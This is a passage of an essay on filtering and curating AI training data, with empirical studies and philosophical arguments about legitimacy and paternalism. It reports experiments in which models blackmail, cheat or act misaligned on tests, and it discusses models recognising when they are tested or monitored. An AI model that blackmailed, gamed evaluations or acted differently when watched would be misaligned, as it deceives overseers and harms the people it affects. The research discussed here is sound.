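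Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seemed to matter more than giving examples of it. Training on conversations in which an AI turned down similar temptations lowered misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while training on answers that also explained the ethics lowered it to 3%. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues had little success with long stories about kind AIs, which devoted many words to plot and scenery. The models also differed greatly in size, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes a story effective.

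How long such effects last seems to depend on what the later training rewards. In the Anthropic experiments they survived reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what models had learned from such documents. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models trained to have a particular character did slightly worse on misalignment tests after reinforcement learning that rewarded misbehaviour.

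AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues on similar grounds that post-training matters much more than stories in the corpus. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made the model cheat more, until further training on its behaviour removed most of the effect. It also predicts that reinforcement learning will take up a growing share of training. That would weaken the influence of the corpus where the two conflict, but there will still be many situations that later training doesn't cover.

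### Belief, prediction or habit

A change in these scores could mean that a model has changed its belief about itself, its prediction about a character, or only its habit of answering a certain type of question. Before post-training, the questions from Tice and colleagues measure the model's prediction about a character. The prompt includes "You are an artificial intelligence", and the researchers describe the result as the model's prediction of how an AI assistant would behave. A model can make that prediction without believing it will behave that way itself, just as a person can predict what Hamlet will do without expecting to do it.

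Habit probably also explains some of the results. The textbook questions covered new situations, but the same model had written them in the same two-option format. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect shrank on these questions and mostly vanished in conversations and tasks, whereas a stable belief should have carried over.

Claude's results are harder to explain as habit, because stories about one kind of situation changed what the model did in another. The models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less. But Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model could have learned a lot about a character called Claude without fully treating those facts as about itself.

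To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could train a model on documents about an AI with an invented name, then vary whether the prompt uses that name, calls the model "you" or describes the model's situation without using either. If the effect appears only with the name, the model has learned about a character. If it appears in all three cases, and in tasks as well as questions, it would be reasonable to say the model has a belief about itself. Tice and colleagues took a step toward this test with stories about an entity called a "special token". When told in the prompt that it was a special token, the model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model did.

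### The dispute over AI safety writing

AI safety researchers write in detail about how AI might deceive people, resist being shut down or seek power, so their work is an obvious target for a filter. Turner does not want them to stop writing. He argues that developers should change how they train models, not what people discuss, and doubts that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of tokens. AI Futures Project likewise argues that developers should clean their data if the problem proves serious. One reader of Turner's essay pointed out that developers would not know to filter this material unless somebody had written about the danger.

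The most direct argument for filtering is that a model would learn from fewer bad examples. Results so far give this modest support, since removing bad examples helped much less than adding good ones. A better argument is that filtering could keep a model from learning how it is tested. Safety papers describe researchers' test scenarios and their methods for monitoring a model's reasoning, and a model that has learned these details may recognise when it is being tested or monitored. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that the models could not have read about it. Like other precise technical facts, these details are easier to filter out than a general attitude. Filtering would still give only limited protection, because a capable model may notice that a scenario looks artificial even if it has never read about the test.

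The main drawback of filtering is that the model would understand the risks less well. Several readers of Turner's essay objected that people will want AI systems to help make more powerful ones safe, which they can't do without knowing what might go wrong. Turner replied that he was worried that statements such as "AI deceives" might make an AI deceive, and was not trying to keep models from finding out that deception exists. The distinction is sound, but a filter cannot apply it, because the same paper may both explain how deception works and suggest that AIs practise it. Examples of AIs behaving well can avoid this problem. Many of the documents Tice and colleagues used describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees why it is tempting and decides against it, so a model learns about the danger along with the better choice.

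People who ask a model about AI would also get worse answers. The blocklist flagged a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, which would be useful to anyone with questions about that policy. The model would also have less information about its own situation. Without documents that mention large language models or the companies that make them, it would learn what it is almost entirely from post-training, where the developer chooses what to tell it.

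Adding good examples can also mislead a model. Some of the added documents were news reports and research papers about things that never happened. A model trained on enough of them might overestimate how trustworthy AI systems are and pass this error on to its users. Anthropic's stories were clearly fictional, which is more honest, but the tests by Slocum and colleagues suggest that labels may not be enough to prevent false beliefs.

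So far the evidence favours adding examples over removing AI safety writing as a whole. Withholding the details of particular tests is easier to defend, because it directly benefits the people running the tests and barely reduces the model's understanding of the risks.

### Leaving out talk of consciousness

Some proposals would also filter what a model reads about AI in order to test whether it has experiences. If a chatbot says that it is conscious, it may only be repeating what people and fictional robots say. The philosopher Susan Schneider helped devise a test that tries to avoid this problem. Researchers would keep an AI system from learning what people have said about consciousness, then ask it about ideas that people seem to grasp through their own experience, such as swapping bodies or surviving the death of one's body. If it still understood these ideas easily, or raised them unprompted,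 its answers would be better evidence of experience than an ordinary chatbot's. The results could matter for what developers owe a model, if they owe it anything.

None of the filtering experiments described so far attempted this. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* came closest, because it flagged documents that contained both a term for AI and the word "consciousness". But it left in writing about human consciousness, and the researchers did not ask the models about experience. Historical models such as talkie were not trained on modern chatbots' descriptions of their own inner lives, but books from before 1931 contain a lot of writing about the soul.

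A filter strict enough for Schneider's purpose would have to remove far more than text containing the word "consciousness". Novels, letters and medical records are full of people who feel pain, dread the dentist or remember a smell, and a capable model could infer a good deal about experience from them. Removing all such text would leave a model with little understanding of people and perhaps too little language to take the test. If the model then said nothing about experience, researchers would not know whether it lacked experience or lacked the vocabulary to describe it.

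Another difficulty, on the persona account, is that a model trained without any discussion of conscious machines might still talk about its feelings, because the people in its corpus talk about theirs. Marks and colleagues note that Claude, when explaining why humans crave sugar, refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", presumably because the Assistant draws on human characters. Post-training would also have to avoid the subject of machine consciousness, since many developers teach their models what to say about it. Marks and colleagues add that training a model to deny that it has moral status could backfire, because the model might infer that the Assistant believes it does and is lying.

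In a smaller, more practical experiment, researchers could train two models on the same text, apart from discussions of machine consciousness, which they would remove from one corpus. They would then ask both models about themselves. If the answers differed, the discussions would account for the difference. If the answers were the same, the models could still have learned them from what people have written about themselves.

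## Whether controlling exposure wrongs the public or the model

A developer who leaves a subject out of the training data affects the people who later ask the model about it. The developer may also wrong the model, if a model can be wronged. Most philosophical writing about controlling what others can learn concerns people, and only some of its arguments apply to a system that has no beliefs before training.

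### Mill on silencing an opinion

John Stuart Mill gave four reasons against suppressing opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). The suppressed opinion may be true, and anyone who denies this assumes they cannot be wrong. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. If the accepted view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. Eventually they may no longer understand what it means, and it will stop influencing what they do.

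The best reply to the first reason is that people can act on a belief without claiming to be infallible. Judges send people to prison on evidence that might be misleading. Mill anticipated this reply and answered that people may rely on a belief because others have been free to refute it and have failed. Suppressing objections therefore removes the justification for relying on the belief. A developer who judged the tram line a success and filtered out criticism of it would make it harder for users, and for the developer, to discover whether the judgement was wrong.

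Mill's last two reasons apply even if the developer is right. Suppose a filter for medical misinformation removes everything homeopaths have written but leaves the articles that debunk them. The model can explain that homeopathy does not work, but it has learned the homeopaths' arguments only from their opponents. Mill thought people should hear arguments from those who believe them, because opponents rarely state them at full strength. Someone hoping to persuade a relative to see a doctor might get poor advice from this model, since it has little information about what the relative finds convincing about homeopathy.

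These arguments protect opinions, but much of what safety filters remove is not opinion. Thomas Scanlon defended a strong version of Mill's principle in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), yet he allowed that the law could stop an inventor from handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas. A recipe gives people the means to do what they already wanted to do, rather than reasons to act, as an argument does. Mill's objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to a filter that removes only methods for making weapons. It applies more to the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, because that filter also flagged a good deal of non-technical writing about the pandemic.

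If a company chooses not to train its model on an opinion, people can still publish that opinion and find it on the web. Mill feared social pressure to conform as much as he feared the law, so the fact that the company is not a government does not settle whether it wrongs the public. But how much the public loses depends on how many people still consult sources other than the model.

### Keeping evidence from people for their own good

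Someone who controls the evidence another person needs should normally hand over all of it, if doing so isn't much of a burden. Alvin Goldman argued in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991) that this rule has exceptions. American courts keep some kinds of evidence from juries, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, partly because jurors might give it too much weight. Goldman compares these court rules to parents keeping dangerous toys away from their children, and writes that the rules protect jurors from their own "folly" (quoted in Pritchard 2013, *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*).

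Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* gives the usual definition of epistemic paternalism, which is interfering with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, and at least partly to improve what they believe or understand. Many filters don't meet the last condition because they aren't meant to improve the user's beliefs. A weapons filter protects possible victims, and a copyright filter protects the company from lawsuits. Defenders of these filters need to show that the benefit to others is worth the loss to the user. Paternalism is at issue when a developer removes bad medical advice, conspiracy theories or propaganda so that users will end up with truer beliefs.

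Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends such practices on the grounds that people overestimate how well they reason. They see why others should take advice but not why they should take it themselves. Offering help is therefore not enough, because those who need it will decline. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in a collection of essays also titled *Epistemic Paternalism*, name two conditions that Ahlstrom-Vij places on justified interference. The alignment condition requires, roughly, that the moral and practical reasons favor the same choice as the reasons to do with truth. The burden-of-proof condition requires good evidence that everyone affected will very probably end up better informed than under the alternatives, including leaving them alone.

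Scanlon objected to protecting people from false beliefs because autonomous people want to weigh reasons for themselves. According to Bernal and Axtell, Ahlstrom-Vij replies that Scanlon was mainly concerned with governments restricting speech, and that paternalistic practices can help people form informed beliefs. This reply is plausible for a filter that removes thousands of machine-written advertisements for a fake cancer cure, since the advertisements would make it hard for users to weigh the evidence on cancer treatment. It is less plausible for a dispute in which informed people take both sides, because the filter's designers would then be weighing the reasons on users' behalf.

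Bullock raises the separate problem of explaining why improving someone's beliefs is valuable enough to justify interfering. If better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, interference that gives people beneficial false beliefs should be justified too. Officials could exaggerate the dangers of drugs, and doctors could deceive patients with sugar pills. If better beliefs matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why anyone may impose them on a competent adult. The alignment condition rules out the deceptive policies because they make people's beliefs worse. But Bullock thinks that allowing paternalism only for the sake of true belief is arbitrary, just as allowing it only for the sake of dental health would be.

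True belief may also be too narrow an aim. Goldman holds that, from a purely epistemic point of view, only true belief ultimately matters. Pritchard illustrates the implication with two identical cups of coffee, where the one from a reliable machine is no better than the other. On this view, a true belief is likewise no better, epistemically, for coming from a reliable source. Pritchard thinks defenders of paternalism should still consider whether knowledge has other kinds of value, such as practical value. Mill worried about people holding correct opinions they cannot defend. If knowledge does have such value, a filter that leaves users in that position achieves less than it seems to.

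The burden-of-proof condition is the hardest for a developer to meet. One piece of evidence usually bears on several questions, and its effect depends on what else a person knows. Removing homeopaths' writing may help most users but hurt a nurse who needs to understand why a patient refuses treatment. A judge only has to consider twelve jurors and one verdict, but a developer would have to consider every possible user and question.

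People also fill gaps in what they are told. Macleod (2023) argues that jurors who lack a piece of information may fill the gap with their own biases, and reports experiments in which 1,131 mock jurors read about a trial. The experiments varied the defendant's race to study how it interacts with evidence of earlier convictions. A model's user could do the same as those jurors, such as by taking a vague answer about a crime as confirmation of a prejudice about who committed it. The model may already have filled the gap itself, for example by inferring from old news that doctors can still prescribe Relyvrio.

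A developer can often avoid the problem by keeping the misleading text and adding an explanation of what is wrong with it, which does not interfere with anyone's inquiry. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, a notice at the top of a false document did little to stop a model from believing it, so the correction would probably have to come from many separate documents. This takes extra work, but it is easier to defend than removal when the purpose is to improve users' beliefs.

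### A censored library, an edited encyclopedia or a discreet expert

Someone who uses a censored library can often tell that something is missing, because the catalogue may list a book that is not on the shelf, or other books may cite it. A model has no catalogue, and its fluent answers look much the same whether it learned from half the literature or all of it.

An encyclopedia is a better comparison in one respect, because people expect its editors to be selective and don't call it censorship when they leave out a minor poet. But readers can see that the poet has no entry, whereas a model may answer questions about the poet even if its training data left the poet out. Editors have also read the entries they publish, while no developer has read the whole training corpus.

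A model that refuses because of post-training resembles a chemist who knows how to make an explosive but won't explain it. The listener learns that there is something to know and can ask someone else. A model trained on filtered data is more like a doctor whose medical school never taught a certain treatment. The doctor sincerely tells patients that nothing more can be done. They have no reason to suspect the doctor of hiding anything, and asking more questions won't help them.

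The comparison with juries also fails here. Bernal and Axtell distinguish people who accept a role knowing that others will withhold information from them, as jurors do, from people who do not know that anyone is interfering. Jurors know that there are rules of evidence, and they can read whatever they like once the trial ends, after days or weeks. Users of a model have usually not agreed to have information withheld, and the omission lasts as long as they use the model. Pritchard asks whether paternalism should at least be limited to what people would have agreed to if informed and rational. Many users would probably agree to a filter against spam, but they would be much less likely to agree to an unannounced filter on one side of a political dispute.

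When few models serve very many people, one source is also less likely to include what another leaves out. Suppose ten libraries choose their books independently, and each has a 20% chance of leaving out a particular book. The chance that all ten leave it out is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same supplier's list, the chance is 20%. Models from different companies resemble the second case to the extent that their developers use the same web crawls and similar filters. Asking a second chatbot is then a poor way to check the first, even though agreement between them feels like confirmation.

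In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) describes how such an environment can weaken people's control over their own beliefs without taking away their freedom. His example is Claire, who grew up among racists and could in principle find out that her beliefs have no scientific basis. Nobody forbids her to look, but the systems she uses may make it harder. He borrows a distinction between epistemic bubbles, which leave out other sources, and echo chambers, which also lead people to distrust those sources. A filter by itself creates a bubble. Claire may still listen to a historian or a neighbour who tells her something the model left out, unless she trusts the model so much that she takes the omission as evidence against what they say.

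The public's complaint is therefore strongest when an omission concerns reasons and not just means, when users cannot detect it, and when the alternatives omit the same material. A supplier does not normally wrong people merely by declining to supply something, as when a bookshop chooses not to stock a title. But declining becomes more like interference as people come to depend on the supplier and can no longer tell that they should look elsewhere.

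### Forming a believer instead of persuading one

The definition of epistemic paternalism no longer fits if the model is the one whose exposure the developer controls. Before pretraining, the weights are random numbers, so there is no inquiry to interfere with and nobody to consult. Pretraining creates the believer and its beliefs together, whereas a censor keeps evidence from people who already have beliefs and could be persuaded by it.

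Upbringing is a closer comparison. Parents choose a child's language, school and stories before the child can have a view about them, and few people think this is wrong in itself. Mill limited his principle of liberty to adults because children still need others' care. Bullock calls interference with people who cannot yet make decisions about their own inquiry "soft" epistemic paternalism, and gives children's education as a possible example. Teachers even tell pupils things that are not quite true, such as that Newton's laws fully describe motion, because this makes the more accurate theory easier to learn later.

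But even an infant exists before its first lesson. The same girl could grow up in a monastery or in a city, and might later regret the childhood she missed. A model pretrained on a different corpus would probably be a different model. In this respect, choosing pretraining data is partly like deciding which child to have. Filtering post-training examples, or making a finished model unlearn something, is closer to interfering with an existing believer. So a method that people consider harsher when applied to adults may be worse for a finished model than for one that does not exist yet, even if both end up with the same beliefs.

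Every corpus leaves out most of what people have said and thought, so omission alone cannot make a corpus objectionable. Even an unfiltered crawl of the web is a selection, since it includes only what people had the time, money and freedom to publish. Anyone who objects on the model's behalf has to explain what is wrong with some selections and not others.

### What separates education from indoctrination

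Philosophers of education have tried to draw this line for children by defining indoctrination in terms of its method, content, aim or result. The debate has had little practical effect. Lang (2009), in *The DDI, ESK, and ME*, found no recorded case in which the dominant definition had led anyone to identify particular indoctrinators or had led indoctrinators to teach differently. Still, a filter may count as indoctrination under one definition but not under another. The definitions also apply when pupils use a chatbot as a tutor.

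Accounts based on method condemn drill, threats and refusing to answer questions. The usual objection is that small children have to learn some things by drill, such as their times tables. These accounts also do not distinguish one selection of training data from another. A patient chatbot that welcomes questions would pass the test however one-sided its corpus was, while pretraining would fail it on any corpus, because no step involves giving the model reasons.

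On content-based accounts, whether teaching is indoctrination depends on what the teacher wants pupils to believe. John Wilson argued in 1964 that the beliefs must be rational. Michael Hand later held that causing belief in any proposition that the evidence does not decisively support is indoctrination, and concluded that faith schools indoctrinate. By this standard, a corpus that contained only praise for the tram line would indoctrinate both the model and the pupils who learned from the model, if they came to believe that the tram was worth the money. Removing virology papers would not indoctrinate anyone, because it teaches no proposition. But somebody has to decide which questions the evidence has settled, and a developer who does so is exercising the power whose legitimacy is in dispute.

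Ivan Snook proposed that teachers indoctrinate if they intend pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. This focus on intention matches the earlier distinction between long-range control and indirect influence. By Snook's standard, a government does wrong if it removes every report of a massacre so that models will deny it happened, but publishers do not if they block web crawlers to protect their income, even if the corpus then fills up with state media. That seems right as a judgement of the publishers, but it doesn't address whether the resulting model is in a bad position.

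Harvey Siegel defines indoctrination by its result. He argues that indoctrinated people hold beliefs, which may be true, in a way that reasons cannot affect. Someone who accepted a belief without good grounds but would give it up if shown good reasons has not been indoctrinated. Of the four accounts, this is the most useful for models because researchers can test it. If a model taught only the hopeful coverage of Relyvrio changes its answer when a user shows it the withdrawal notice, and then reasons consistently from the new fact, it was misinformed but not indoctrinated. The models of Slocum and colleagues, which mostly kept their implanted beliefs when challenged, come closer to indoctrination.

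Lang objects that Siegel's ideal, a reasoner who weighs the evidence impartially and alone, does not exist. He draws on the feminist philosopher Lorraine Code to point out that people depend on what others tell them and always judge from a particular social position. Teaching pupils to see themselves as self-sufficient reasoners could then be a form of indoctrination too. The objection applies even more to models, which learn almost entirely from what people have written. Whether a belief responds to reasons is still a valid test, but the objection suggests also testing whether the learner has heard from people in enough different positions to recognise a good reason.

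On these grounds, a filter that damages a learner's ability to correct itself is worse than one that only leaves it ignorant. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about the missing subject when given an abstract on it. A model trained on data stripped of all criticism of a government, and taught that foreign critics always lie, would be much less able to learn from a critic's report.

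### Willing servants

All of this describes a model's position as better or worse, but it doesn't show that anyone has wronged the model. On a common view, only something with moral status, meaning something that matters for its own sake, can be wronged. Leaving a town off a map makes the map worse and may wrong a traveller, but it doesn't wrong the map. Many people think that present AI systems also lack moral status. If they are right, everything objectionable about a filter is a wrong to the people who use the model or whom it describes.

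In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines future AI systems that have moral status and are about as intelligent as people. They want only to serve humans, enjoy doing so, never act immorally and could leave at any time. They have had these desires from the start, so nobody has overwritten earlier ones. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, which he understands as the ability to govern oneself.

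Bales's first reason is that all of such a system's aims would derive from someone else's. It would vacuum because a human wants a clean room and cook because a human wants to eat. He compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites only the guests he likes. She is content but seems to lack self-respect, and even she has some wishes of her own, which the system would not.

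His second reason concerns how the desires arose. In an example from Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth to make her just like Ann, a hard-working graduate student. The two now have the same desires, but only Ann's seem to be her own. Since everyone's desires have outside causes, Bales needs to explain which causes are illegitimate. On Mele's account, a cause is illegitimate if it compels people by giving them desires they are psychologically unable to shed. Bales prefers to say that an outside influence is illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for a being's agency, as creating someone to be a tool does.

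Steve Petersen has defended the creation of willing servants. One argument for his view is that breeders gave labradors a love of fetching because it suited hunters, and few people object. Bales answers that labradors want many things for themselves and are less sophisticated than the systems he has in mind. A second argument is that the servants are no worse off, because without the desire to serve they would not have existed. Bales replies that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may wrong her without harming her. Similarly, it would be wrong to have a child in order to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life was better than no life.

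Bales says the argument depends on theories of autonomy that take account of a person's history and relationships. Someone who thinks autonomy requires only that people now endorse their own desires can reject it. Bales also admits that he may be treating a human need as a universal one. But if his replies work, they also answer those who defend filtering by arguing that no model is made worse off by its corpus, because a different corpus would have produced a different model.

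Bales's argument is about desires, so it does not show that leaving out facts wrongs a model. Most filters would not change a model's aims, but some could shape what a model wants by limiting what it can think of. Bales uses the example of the Deltas in *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions with electric shocks to hate flowers so that they will not waste time on nature. Leaving flowers out of a training corpus would have much the same effect without shocks. If a model had moral status, removing every text in which an artificial being wants something for itself would be open to the same objection.

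Bales does not think designing a mind is always wrong. He suggests that the mind can still be autonomous if its designer chooses its goals for the sake of its flourishing and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them. Adding stories about AI systems that behave well could meet this standard, as a moral upbringing does, provided the model can still question what the stories teach.

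### Who answers for what a model believes

Even if a model cannot be wronged, its beliefs can wrong other people. Ma and Valton discuss COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, a score of 8, and Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery, a score of 3. A judge who relied on these scores might sentence Borden unjustly. Some philosophers think that a prejudiced belief wrongs the person it is about even if nobody acts on it. Ma and Valton disagree with each other about whether this is true in Borden's case.

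They hold that the designers or deployers of present systems are generally responsible for such beliefs, because the systems lack the relevant kind of agency. They speculate that future systems might bear more responsibility than people do. People can say in their defense that they cannot choose their beliefs and that they have limited time and memory. An AI system might be able to delete stored information at will, and it makes fewer errors of certain kinds.

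Filtering weakens this argument. Greater speed and memory help a reasoner use the evidence it has, but they don't supply evidence that someone else removed. A perfectly rational system trained on one-sided crime reports would reach one-sided conclusions. It could be blamed for failing to search for missing evidence when it had the means and a reason to suspect a gap, but not for the gap itself. So as models become better reasoners, a larger share of their remaining errors will come from their evidence, and the people who selected that evidence will be responsible for those errors.

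### A model that approves its own corpus

Letting the model choose its own training data might seem to answer the charge that others have imposed its beliefs on it. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes a procedure, called iterative corpus curation, that could be read this way. It needs a constitution, meaning a written statement of what content is acceptable:

1. Train a model on the whole corpus.
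2. Have the model score every document for how badly it violates the constitution, and remove those that score at or above a threshold.
3. Train a new model on what is left, and repeat.

Young's purpose is to make models safer and easier to oversee, not to obtain their consent. The procedure must eventually stop changing the corpus, because each round either removes documents or leaves everything as it was, and the number of documents is finite. The final corpus C* is what Young calls self-consistent:

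Score(Train(C*), d, φ) < τ for every document d in C*

Here φ is the constitution and τ is the threshold. In words, a model trained on this corpus approves of everything in it.

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the filter, so the result guarantees very little. If the models rejected every document, the procedure would end with an empty corpus, which meets the definition because it contains nothing to reject. If the constitution classed criticism of the government as harmful, the procedure could end with a corpus of praise for the government and a model that would not filter it any further. Young acknowledges that the outcome inherits the constitution's flaws, and that the procedure guarantees self-consistency but not agreement with human values.

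Nobody has yet tested the proposal, and its other mathematical claims need strong assumptions. If every round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, then (1 − p)ⁿ of it is left after n rounds. But running an unchanged filter again on the same text removes nothing new, so progress depends on each new model noticing what the last one missed. Young also offers a lower limit on how much useful text survives:

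K ≥ 1 − S × |B| / |U|

K is the share of useful documents kept, S is the share of harmful documents removed, |U| is the number of useful documents, and |B| is the number that are both useful and harmful. If 50 of 1,000 useful documents are also harmful, removing all the harmful ones should leave at least 95% of the useful ones. But if the filter also removes 200 useful documents that are harmless, only 75% are left. The limit ignores such mistakes, which can make up most of what a real filter removes.

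Even if the procedure worked as intended, the final model's approval would be poor evidence of consent. Consent normally requires that people understand what they are agreeing to and could have refused. The final model judges only the documents that earlier rounds kept, and the procedure has no step for restoring the ones they removed. The model also applies standards that people wrote, and the earlier filtering shaped how it interprets them. The daughter in the monastery might likewise approve of every book in its library, but her approval would show only that her upbringing had shaped her as intended.

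A standard that dismissed any approval shaped by earlier influences would be too strict, because no adult could then endorse their own upbringing. The philosopher John Christman has suggested, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if they would not reject it after considering how they came to have it. A developer could apply a similar test by telling the finished model how the filter worked, showing it a sample of what was removed and asking whether it would restore any of that material. The answer would mean more if the model sometimes said yes, and if the developer had not trained it to approve of the filtering.

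A second check would use judges trained on different data. Young gives the example of a document that the first model scores at 0.4 and keeps, but the second scores at 0.6 and removes. Young sees such disagreements as a way to study how training data changes a model's reading of the constitution. They also show where a model's approval depends on the earlier filtering. If models trained on the full corpus, the filtered corpus and texts from other countries all favored removing a document, their agreement would be better evidence that the removal was reasonable than the approval of the last model in the series. It would still not be consent, since none of them could have declined to be trained.

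## Who may decide what is left out

If a filter has shaped the model's standards, the model's approval cannot give the developer a right to use that filter. The right would have to come from people, and it is unclear which people could grant it. Suppose a company removes thousands of advertisements for fake cancer cures from its training data, and its users end up better informed. A user could still ask what entitled the company to choose for everyone, which is a question about legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) gives the example of a bail hearing, where a defendant may ask why Magistrate Smith sets the conditions and not Joe. Showing that Smith decides well doesn't answer the defendant, because Joe might decide just as well.

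### Three questions about power

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. Beliefs are attitudes in this sense, so a developer has power over the people who rely on its model. Lazar thinks power is not always bad, but its holders always have to justify it because it is in tension with other people's liberty, equal standing and control over their shared life. He asks what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it.

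The purpose of a filter against engineered viruses is a good answer to the "what" question. To answer the "how" question, the developer would have to remove no more than that purpose requires, follow clear rules that people can know in advance, and treat like cases alike. Those affected would also need a way to challenge the developer's decisions and, eventually, to replace the people who make them. On the "who" question, Lazar holds that people have a right to govern others only if those others have democratically authorised them.

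An institution can pass one of these tests and fail another. In a handout on the same ideas, Lazar describes Facebook's Oversight Board as legitimate in how it acts but lacking authority. A company that published its blocklist and heard appeals would be in the same position. Lazar describes Australia's approach to asylum as having authority but lacking legitimacy. The same would be true of a parliament that ordered the removal of every text on drug use and let nobody contest the order.

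Some philosophers think competence is enough to give someone authority. Lazar replies that using power well may give someone a strong claim to authority, but that they also need at least a licence from the political community. A good enough purpose can sometimes outweigh the lack of a licence, but only if every other way to achieve something comparable would be at least as objectionable.

These standards are looser when little is at stake. A student who trains a small model only on sonnets needs nobody's permission. A filter in a popular assistant may also have little effect on any one conversation, but Lazar points out that modest effects on many people can add up to a great deal of power. In his view, social media companies govern people when they determine what information reaches their users. It is less clear that a pretraining filter governs people, because nobody has to use a particular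 model. The case is stronger when a school or a benefits office adopts the model, because pupils and claimants are then subject to a selection they did not choose.

### Fair procedures when people disagree about values

Even a democratic authority has to consider people who reasonably disagree with it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel follows John Rawls in arguing that someone who had found the true moral theory still could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and reasoning. Building a powerful technology on that theory would therefore impose it on people who do not accept it. Gabriel instead looks for a fair way to choose principles, and discusses three possible methods.

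One way to decide what to leave out is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. A Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist could all want recipes for nerve gas left out of a corpus. But people who accept the same principle may still disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed over how to interpret and apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. People could easily agree to exclude "harmful content" and still disagree about what counts as harmful.

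Another approach is to ask what rules people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who did not know whether they would support or oppose the tram line would be unlikely to agree to a filter that removed its critics. They might well accept a filter against weapon recipes, since they would be much more likely to be a potential victim than a weapons researcher. But this agreement is hypothetical, and developers may too easily assume that people would choose the rules the developers already favor.

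Adding up people's actual opinions avoids this problem but may not produce an answer. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on what to do with homeopaths' writing:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep it as it is | Keep it and add corrections | Remove it |
| B | Keep it and add corrections | Remove it | Keep it as it is |
| C | Remove it | Keep it as it is | Keep it and add corrections |

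Two-thirds of the groups prefer keeping the writing as it is to adding corrections, two-thirds prefer corrections to removal, and two-thirds prefer removal to keeping it as it is. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. Gabriel traces such problems from Condorcet to Kenneth Arrow, whose work led to many proofs that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet even mild conditions of reasonableness.

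In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should follow principles chosen through a fair process, because developers owe a justification to the people their systems affect. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that agreeing on a procedure does not solve other problems, including conflicts over who has a say and failures of information. For example, a citizens' panel could vote fairly for the filter in *Deep Ignorance* without knowing that the filter flags news about oil prices.

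### Where the authority to filter might come from

A developer could argue that it may decide what to leave out because it paid for the computers, owns the model, and is free to express itself. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts, and choosing texts for a corpus looks similar. This is a good reason for governments not to dictate what goes into a corpus, but it does not entitle the developer to shape other people's beliefs without their knowledge. Newspaper readers can see what the editors chose and allow for their leanings, but users of a model cannot see its corpus. The developer's argument is weakest when people have no choice about dealing with the model, such as when a benefits office uses it.

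Experts have a better claim than the public to decide technical questions. Virologists, unlike most voters, know which findings would help someone make a virus more dangerous. But they cannot settle with virology alone how much harmless biology the public should give up to be safer. People who agree on all the science could still disagree about where to set the threshold for a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

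Public consultation could help settle such trade-offs, and it gives a say to people experts may overlook. But Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that crowdsourcing, training on people's ratings and written constitutions all fail to make a model's answers politically legitimate where reasonable people disagree about morality. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that a system can reflect the majority's values and still place serious burdens on minorities. A majority that voted to remove indecent pages might remove a disproportionate amount of writing about LGBTQ+ people, as the C4 word list did. A company with users in a hundred countries would also have to decide whom to consult.

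If enough developers competed and filtered their data differently, people might not need to agree on what to leave out. Users could choose between models, so no single developer's choices would bind them, and comparing models might reveal mistakes in one corpus. But users would have to know how the models differ. The models would also need to have different gaps, which is unlikely if developers use the same web crawls. Some people would choose whichever model confirmed their opinions. Competition also undermines filters that remove information about weapons, because an attacker needs only one capable model trained without the filter.

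Law is the usual way of making decisions that bind people who disagree. A legislature can authorise a filter, limit it and let people appeal to the courts, which comes closest to what Lazar requires. But governments have a strong interest in what people believe about them, which makes them poor judges of which political evidence a model should learn from, even when they are elected.

### China's rules on training data

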